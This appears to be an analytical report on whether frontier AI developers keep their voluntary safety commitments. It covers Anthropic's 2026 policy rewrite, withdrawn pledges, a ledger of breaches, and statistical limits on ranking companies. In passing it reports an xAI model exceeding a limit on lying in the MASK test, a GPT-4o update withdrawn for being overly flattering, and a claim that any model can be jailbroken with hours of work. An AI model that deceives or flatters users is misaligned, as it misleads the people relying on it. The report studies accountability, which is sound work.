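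Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not the company. He says he always saw the original policy as a first version. Anthropic could revise it at any time and had written that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a large voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably.

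Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy is how it affected Anthropic's judgment of its own models. People understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model reached the next danger thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks pausing alone would have been a mistake, because some rivals would have taken advantage of it and the public would probably have seen it as a false alarm. So the staff who assessed a model knew that finding it dangerous could badly damage the company and do little good. Karnofsky expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write now that Anthropic no longer has to stop if the findings are unwelcome.

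Some critics ask what a commitment is worth if Anthropic can revise it at any time. Karnofsky replies that he started pushing for this revision in February 2025 and needed a year of effort to get it through. He wants revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but he also wants critics to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening a promise is bad.

### The case that Anthropic broke its word

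Anthropic's critics mostly agree that the company could not have kept its old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that a company has to answer for breaking a promise even if breaking it was the right decision. Mowshowitz quotes this objection and agrees with it.

Habryka's evidence is what Anthropic employees said about the policy at the time. When a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted its sentence about pausing. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them.

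Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, described the rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied, "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments." On this view, a promise the developer can cancel at will was never a commitment.

Taken literally, that argument would help Anthropic in a count of breaches. If the pause sentence was never a commitment, Anthropic had nothing to break, and the sentence shouldn't count in the denominator either. Mowshowitz avoids this result by arguing that people relied on the promise, and that if Anthropic hasn't broken its commitments, it was using the word "commitment" in a highly misleading way. He also points out that the old exception applied when a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first, which makes it hard to call the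 rewrite a mere clarification.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two camps. They note that the promise had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic didn't correct the many people who read it as binding. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

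The two sides disagree mainly about whether the promise was the published text or what Anthropic let people believe. The rewrite was a breach only if the promise was what people were led to believe, because the text allowed the procedure Anthropic used to change it. This report goes by the published text, so it counts the rewrite as a withdrawal.

A frozen list doesn't yet show a broken pause promise either. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. If it does, the old wording would count against it but would be hard to apply, because Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards whose absence was supposed to trigger a pause.

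### The promise to define the next level

The missing definition of ASL-4 had caused an earlier dispute. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but its policy still didn't define ASL-4 in full. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of going back on its word in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

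Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked. Lovely found that the main version history on Anthropic's website didn't mention the removal of this promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. Anthropic then added that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold, and that the new policy had no detailed ones.

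A reader of Lovely's article raised a further possible defense, that Anthropic arguably hadn't "reached" ASL-3 at all. Anthropic said it was applying the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and hadn't determined that Opus 4 had definitely passed the threshold. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release.

Whether Anthropic broke this promise depends on how withdrawals are counted. Under the policy in force in May 2025 it did not, because it had withdrawn the promise seven months earlier. If the list of commitments is frozen, so that withdrawn promises still count, the promise fell due when Opus 4 was released and Anthropic missed part of it, though the company can dispute that.

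### The separate document for California

In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance document for SB 53, separate from its voluntary one, and praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, and its praise had been about transparency practices such as publishing a framework. But the pause promise was in the voluntary document, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from removing it.

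Gallagher says Anthropic's compliance document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Future of Life Institute is a little more favorable, saying the document links thresholds to safety arguments that Anthropic must make and explains how the company decides whether a model needs more protection. The document also covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic had listed as a danger under assessment in its voluntary policy until it removed them in February. Anyone who records a withdrawal should therefore check whether the promise still appears in another of the company's documents.

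Publishing the compliance document withdrew no commitments, so it doesn't add to a count of broken ones. It matters for future withdrawals because Anthropic can weaken its most detailed promises without changing the document it is legally required to follow.

### The other pause pledges

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. The evidence that Anthropic did so is much stronger than the evidence that the others did.

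Anthropic's old and new wording are both public, and the company agrees that it made the change.

For OpenAI, the finding rests on a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards in light of the risks other developers' models already pose. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it announces the adjustment, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. But the same version requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, the duty critics cited after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has therefore weakened its pledge at most and has not withdrawn it.

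One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute's summary doesn't include the old and new wording, so this remains the reviewer's interpretation. Google did weaken a different promise, about updating safety cases, in September 2025.

The charge against Meta is similar, and the summary doesn't give the wording for it either. Meta published a second version of its framework in April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The reviewers also credited Meta with provisions on loss of control, so a revision can weaken one promise while strengthening other parts of the document.

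The finding doesn't mention xAI, which had no such pledge to weaken.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all currently lack robust commitments against releasing models they judge to be highly dangerous. This is compatible with the institute's finding, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google once had stronger commitments.

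In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these statements apply only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to stop first, so the statements don't replace a pledge to stop alone.

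### The order with withdrawals included

The next table lists the withdrawals on record for the five companies. It includes promises that a company changed between February 2025 and August 2026, or that were originally due in that period. Like the ledger, it counts the February 2026 rewrite as one event.

| Company | What it withdrew or weakened | When | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Promise to define ASL-4 in advance | October 2024 | Original wording; Anthropic confirms the change |
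| Anthropic | Security requirements | May 2025 | One reader's account |
| Anthropic | Promise to pause | February 2026 | Old and new wording |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that don't depend on competitors | April 2025 | New wording and a reviewer's judgment |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" | September 2025 | Old and new wording |
| Google DeepMind | Promise to pause | By June 2026 | A reviewer's judgment |
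| Meta | Promise to pause | By June 2026 | A reviewer's judgment |
| xAI | Limit on lying in the MASK test | June 2026 | Old and new wording |

xAI did have something to withdraw after all. It broke the MASK limit in August 2025 and replaced it ten months later. The totals below count that promise once, because counting both the breach and the deletion would charge xAI twice for the same promise.

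The strict column adds the four withdrawals with good evidence (two from Anthropic and one each from Google and xAI) to the strict count of breaches. The last column adds all the withdrawals to the broad count. The frozen-list column adds a withdrawn promise only if the company's conduct has since fallen short of the old wording. All the totals were calculated for this report.

| Company | Broad count, withdrawals left out | Broad count, frozen list | Strict count plus withdrawals | Broad count plus withdrawals |
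| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic | No entry | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | No entry | No entry | No entry | 1 |

Anthropic's position changes the most. It has no entry when withdrawals are left out, ties with xAI on the frozen list, and has the worst record of the five on the strict count. It is third on the broad count with withdrawals, behind OpenAI and Google. xAI's total is 1 in every column.

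The order changes slightly if the entries that concern each developer's framework are divided by the number of commitments in that framework. Using Zhu's commitment counts from *Silent Revision*, with one added to Anthropic's for the ASL-4 promise it had already removed, Google has 3 entries for 39 commitments (0.077), OpenAI 3 for 41 (0.073), Anthropic 3 for 70 (0.043), xAI 1 for 43 (0.023) and Meta 1 for 49 (0.020). Anthropic's long list of promises lowers its rate here, but in the plain count it gave the company more to withdraw.

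Counting the February rewrite as one event also favors Anthropic. If the pause, the security level and the affirmative case were counted separately, Anthropic's broad total would rise from 3 to 5 and tie with OpenAI's. Splitting the other developers' changes the same way would require their exact wording, which isn't on record for Google's and Meta's pause pledges.

### What each measure rewards

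Deletion is one of several ways to improve a score without behaving any better. The company with ten promises and two breaches could use any of these:

| What the company does | Rate on its current list | Rate on a frozen list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2/10 = 20% | 20% |
| Padding: adds ten promises that it would keep anyway | 2/20 = 10% | 10% |
| Splitting: divides each of the eight kept promises in two | 2/18 = 11% | 20% |
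| Vagueness: rewords the two so that nobody can show a breach | 0/10 = 0% | 20% |
| Deletion: removes the two before they fall due | 0/8 = 0% | 20% |

Freezing the list of promises prevents every form of manipulation except padding, because new promises still join the list on the day the company makes them. An analyst could also prevent padding by tracking only the promises in force on one chosen day, but then a company would get no credit for good promises it made later.

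The other measures also have weaknesses. A developer can keep a plain count of broken commitments low by promising little, and can do better under specificity weighting by setting exact limits that are easy to meet. Releasing many small models lowers its rate of broken commitments per release. Setting dates only for nearly finished work protects its share of commitments met on time, and publishing documents raises its grade for conduct.

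None of these measures, including a frozen list, can detect a company that promises only what it was going to do anyway. Political scientists have studied the same problem in treaties, most of which governments keep. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is often high because treaties ask governments for little more than they would have done without them. They therefore doubted that high compliance shows treaties work well without much enforcement. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deep agreements need stronger enforcement.

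Anthropic says it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. With easier safeguards, it might have kept the pause promise indefinitely, with no breach or withdrawal on its record.

Anthropic's old policy did require some work that the company would not otherwise have done. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks aimed at getting help with weapons. Teams across the company had to cooperate on work that many of them would otherwise have given lower priority. Habryka doubts that this achieved much, since he thinks anyone can still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, though he says he hasn't studied the question closely. Anthropic withdrew the requirements for the next level, which demanded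 even more, including protection against state-backed hackers.

The policy had little enforcement behind it. Gallagher reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors wouldn't tolerate promises that cut into returns. Karnofsky describes the main pressure to comply as embarrassment. A count that includes withdrawals would make them more embarrassing, which is an argument for including them.

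But counting withdrawn commitments as broken would also discourage ambitious promises, because companies are most likely to have to take those back. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had believed people would treat later loosening as dishonorable. A company that follows this reasoning will promise less from the start, so its record will look better.

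Recording how each withdrawal happened can reduce this effect. Anthropic announced and explained the end of its pause promise before any model had triggered it. It removed the ASL-4 promise with much less notice, but also before it came due. xAI dropped the MASK limit only after releasing a model that exceeded it. A simple count would treat these three withdrawals alike, although only xAI had broken its promise while it was in force.

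## How scrutiny and small numbers limit any ranking

The ledger contains only the seven breaches that somebody noticed. OpenAI has four and Google has two. This could be because OpenAI breaks its commitments more often, because more people watch OpenAI, or because of chance.

### Who found each breach

| Ledger entry | Who raised it | What gave it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | Journalists | No system card at launch |
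| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists, later campaigners and UK lawmakers | No model card at launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Journalists | No system card |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | A watchdog, AI Lab Watch | A score in xAI's own model card |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog, The Midas Project | OpenAI's own system card |
| Google, Deep Think | A watchdog, The Midas Project | A benchmark score that Google published without new safety results |
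| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI gave the facts, outside experts made the charge | OpenAI's disclosure |

Journalists raised three of the seven entries, watchdogs raised three, and governments found none. OpenAI itself disclosed the facts behind the seventh, although they involved a break-in at another company, which would have been hard to keep secret.

All seven cases rest on something the company published or visibly failed to publish, and none came from an audit, an inspection or a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standardized external audits. A lapse inside a company that publishes nothing about it is therefore very unlikely to be counted.

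### Whether openness gets companies caught

If xAI had left the 71.9% figure out of its model card, the strict count would be zero for all five companies. xAI published it but, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, never directly acknowledged that it had broken its framework.

OpenAI's caution also contributed to one of the entries counted against it. The company says in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. That choice triggered the disputed safeguard requirements. If OpenAI had waited for proof, as a less careful company could have, critics would have had no requirement to cite.

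It is harder to show that openness raises a company's count in general. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed eight OpenAI reports on how people had misused its models (two share a title and a link, so there may be only seven), two from Anthropic and one from Google. It found none on Meta's frontier models or from xAI. OpenAI, Google and xAI fall in the same order on the broad count, but Anthropic doesn't fit because it has the best grade of the five for sharing information and no entries in that count. Reports about customers' misuse are also only a rough guide to how much a company reveals about its own lapses.

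The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five, so each company decides whether to disclose its failures. Anthropic disclosed its three-day delay in 2024, and OpenAI told the institute that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding the model overly flattering. Companies also differ in their ability to find their own failures. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies they studied at 0% for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail.

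The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would make self-reporting more regular. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports would help a public ledger only if the authorities published them.

Critics also choose whom to pursue. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* says the group wants Google held accountable partly to protect the legitimacy of the AI summits and to ease the passage of regulation, which are both reasons to pick a prominent target. The ledger has no entry for xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report that July, although Fortune recalled that the company had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Adding that entry would double xAI's rate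 on the broadest commitment count from 10% to 20%, almost the same as OpenAI's 21%.

### What hospitals show about looking harder

Surveillance bias occurs when some institutions look harder for a problem than others and so find more of it. Medical researchers have measured it for blood clots after surgery. High clot rates lower US hospitals' published ratings, but a clot is counted only if a clinician finds it.

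Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical stays at 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots, after adjusting for how sick the patients were. Hospitals with more marks of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%) but had a third more recorded clots. Choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have steered patients away from some of the better ones. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, note that several studies have found the same bias.

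The number of broken commitments recorded for an AI company, like the number of clots recorded at a hospital, depends on both how often something went wrong and how hard people looked. The hospitals that scanned the most recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that scanned the least. OpenAI's breach rate per commitment is 2.2 times Google's. If OpenAI gets as much extra scrutiny as patients at the most-scanned hospitals got, scrutiny alone could produce the whole gap.

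The hospital study gives a good reason to distrust counts of AI companies' broken commitments, but no factor for adjusting them. Bilimoria and colleagues could count scans, but nobody counts the hours that journalists and watchdogs spend on each company. A breach, unlike a clot, also often depends on how someone reads a promise.

Regular audits of every company on the same terms would come closest to equal scrutiny. Gallagher mentions one organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, that is starting to build the means for such audits. But Gallagher also expects that an auditor checking Anthropic against its California compliance document would probably find no fault, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. Even with equal scrutiny, companies' records wouldn't be comparable if some had made promises that were easier to keep.

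### What chance alone could produce

Even if everyone watched the five companies equally closely, luck would still affect their records. A company with an independent 10% chance of breaking each of ten promises has about a 35% chance of keeping them all and about a 7% chance of breaking three or more.

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true breach rates that fit a record reasonably well. Suppose a company has broken 3 of 20 commitments, or 15%. The upper end of the interval is 38%, because a company with that true rate would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer breaches. The lower end is about 3%, because at that rate the chance of three or more breaches is also 2.5%. For 1 breach in 5 commitments, the interval runs from about 1% to 72%, so the company could break almost none of its commitments or most of them.

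The next table gives the intervals for two of the earlier denominators, commitments and releases. Commitments are counted coarsely, as each company's framework plus the White House and Seoul lists. Releases include all models and significant updates. The intervals were calculated for this reference from the broad count.

| Company | Breaches per commitment | 95% interval | Breaches per release | 95% interval |
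| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 4/19 = 21% | 6% to 46% | 3/23 = 13% | 3% to 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 2/21 = 10% | 1% to 30% | 2/16 = 13% | 2% to 38% |
| xAI | 1/10 = 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 1/9 = 11% | 0.3% to 48% |
| Anthropic | No entry | None | No entry | None |
| Meta | No entry | None | No entry | None |

All the intervals overlap heavily. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to test the widest gap, between OpenAI and Google, directly. The two companies have 40 commitments and 6 breaches between them. If the breaches had fallen on those commitments at random, OpenAI would have had four or more of them 28% of the time. The same calculation for OpenAI and xAI gives 42%.

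The strict count is no better a basis for a ranking. Its only breach is xAI's, and xAI has 10 of the three companies' 50 commitments. If every commitment were equally likely to be broken, a single breach would be xAI's one time in five.

### The funnel plot

Hospital statisticians had good reason to distrust ranked lists. *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis* notes that the order can vary widely from year to year, and that even the results of institutions at the top and bottom may fall within the range expected by chance. In 2005, the British statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed the funnel plot as an alternative. According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, the funnel plot has become the standard way to evaluate the quality of care.

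In a funnel plot, each institution is a dot. Its height shows its rate of bad outcomes, and its distance to the right shows how precisely that rate is known, which for a yes-or-no outcome is measured by the number of cases. A horizontal line marks the average or a target. Two curves, one above the line and one below, show how far luck could move an institution whose true rate is average. They are usually drawn so that such an institution falls between them 95% of the time. The curves are far apart on the left, where institutions have few cases, and move closer together to the right, forming a funnel. A dot outside the funnel probably differs from the average, but the plot doesn't rank the dots inside it.

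If each commitment counts as a case, the average breach rate for OpenAI, Google and xAI is 7 in 50, or 14%. OpenAI or Google would need at least 7 breaches to be above the funnel, and xAI would need 5. They have 4, 2 and 1 respectively, so all three are well inside it. No company could fall below the funnel either. A company with no breaches would need at least 25 commitments to be distinguishable from the average. Anthropic has 19 on this count and Meta has 18, so neither would fall below the funnel even if their blanks were genuine zeros.

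A dot inside the funnel is weak evidence of good conduct when the numbers are this small. If OpenAI's true rate were 30%, more than twice the average, its dot would still have only a one-in-three chance of falling outside the funnel. The average is also a poor standard here, because more than half of the breaches used to calculate it are OpenAI's. A funnel plot can use an external target instead, and for a promise the obvious target is zero. One proven breach is enough to miss that target, but the plot then adds nothing to the known fact that the company broke its word.

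Funnel plots also need complete data. *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis* warns that they are biased unless they include every patient, but the ledger includes only breaches that came to light. The curves account for chance but not for unequal scrutiny, so a company could fall outside the funnel just because more people were watching it.

### Breaches that share a cause

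The intervals assume that each commitment is kept or broken independently, but one decision inside a company can break several promises. Two of OpenAI's four entries, GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face break-in, raised doubts about the same misalignment safeguards, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The other two, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, concern safety reports and came within about two months of each other. Both of Google's entries concern safety results it was slow to publish.

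If entries with the same likely cause are counted as one, OpenAI has two, Google one and xAI one. That would cut OpenAI's lead over Google from two entries to one, but the grouping is a guess because outsiders can't see who made each decision.

A company's record also provides less information if its commitments tend to be kept or broken together. If their correlation is only 0.1, where 1 means that all are kept or all are broken, OpenAI's 19 commitments carry about as much information as 7 independent ones. One breach in 7 gives an interval of 0.4% to 58% for the breach rate.

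Over-dispersion is variation between institutions beyond what chance would explain. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* accounts for it by adding a second set of limits to its funnel plots. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes a funnel that stops narrowing as volume grows, because adjustment for patients' risk is never perfect. The same would apply to AI companies with hundreds of commitments each, since some would have made harder promises than others.

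### When coders disagree

Intervals also don't account for the possibility that two careful readers disagree about whether a breach happened. The two scorers in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* initially agreed on 75.6% of their judgments. The companies ultimately earned about 53% of the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the wording of the commitments, uncertainty about how they apply to each company, and differences in how much detail companies publish.

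Disagreement on that scale makes close results uncertain. If coin tosses had settled the seven or so disputed scores per company, the gap between two companies would typically shift by about two points. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic could easily vanish, but its five-point lead over Meta probably wouldn't. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the team discussed the disputed scores, which is presumably more reliable than tossing coins.

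No second coder has checked the ledger. At the same rate of disagreement, another reader would dispute one or two of its seven entries, and removing two of OpenAI's would tie OpenAI with Google. A different watchdog can also produce a very different list. ControlAI contrasts four of Anthropic's statements, three of them about lobbying, with the company's later conduct, while the ledger has no entry for Anthropic. ControlAI collects inconsistencies as well as broken promises, so each list can be correct under its own criteria.

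A court might not settle the matter either. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Severity

Google's six-page safety report, which came three weeks late, counts as one breach, as does a break-in at another company. An expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune (2025), but nobody has claimed that the delay hurt anyone. Neither a rate nor an interval reflects this difference in severity.

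To weight entries by severity, someone would have to decide how many late reports equal one break-in, and no agreed scale exists. But OpenAI stays worst on the broad count whatever the weights, because it has at least as many entries of every type as Google or xAI. OpenAI and Google each have two entries for late or missing safety results. OpenAI and xAI each have one for releasing a model over a limit or allegedly without a required safeguard, and only OpenAI has an entry for a break-in.

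The order of Google and xAI is less settled. Google looks worse than xAI if every entry counts the same, but better if one release over a safety limit matters more than two slow reports.

When broken commitments are divided by releases, OpenAI is no longer clearly the worst, because the break-in is no longer counted and OpenAI has so many releases. xAI then ranks worst if a safeguard lapse counts for more than about 1.3 late reports.

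### Which pairs can still be ordered

Five companies make ten pairs, and the breach rates don't reliably rank the companies in any pair. Seven pairs include Anthropic or Meta, which have no breach rate, and the rates in the other three are too close to distinguish.

Other evidence supports ranking some pairs of companies. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta and xAI on every scorecard that covers them, and the gaps on the Future of Life Institute's index were large in each of its last two editions. These results rank four pairs by safety practice and published policy, not by how well the companies keep promises. No uncertainty interval can be calculated from the index because the institute doesn't publish how much its reviewers' grades vary.

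Of the five developers, xAI was the last to finish the framework due by the Seoul deadline. Chance has little effect on this comparison, because all five made the same promise and the publication dates were public. But the comparison covers only one promise, and whether xAI broke it depends on whether its draft counts.

Google's place relative to Meta and xAI varies between scorecards, and the rankings of Meta and xAI differ between the two editions of the index. The order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is more consistent, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one panel.

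More data could distinguish OpenAI's rate from Google's, but collecting enough would take a long time. If their true rates were the 21% and 10% recorded so far, each company would need about 150 commitments on record, up from roughly 20 now, for a standard test to detect the difference 80% of the time.
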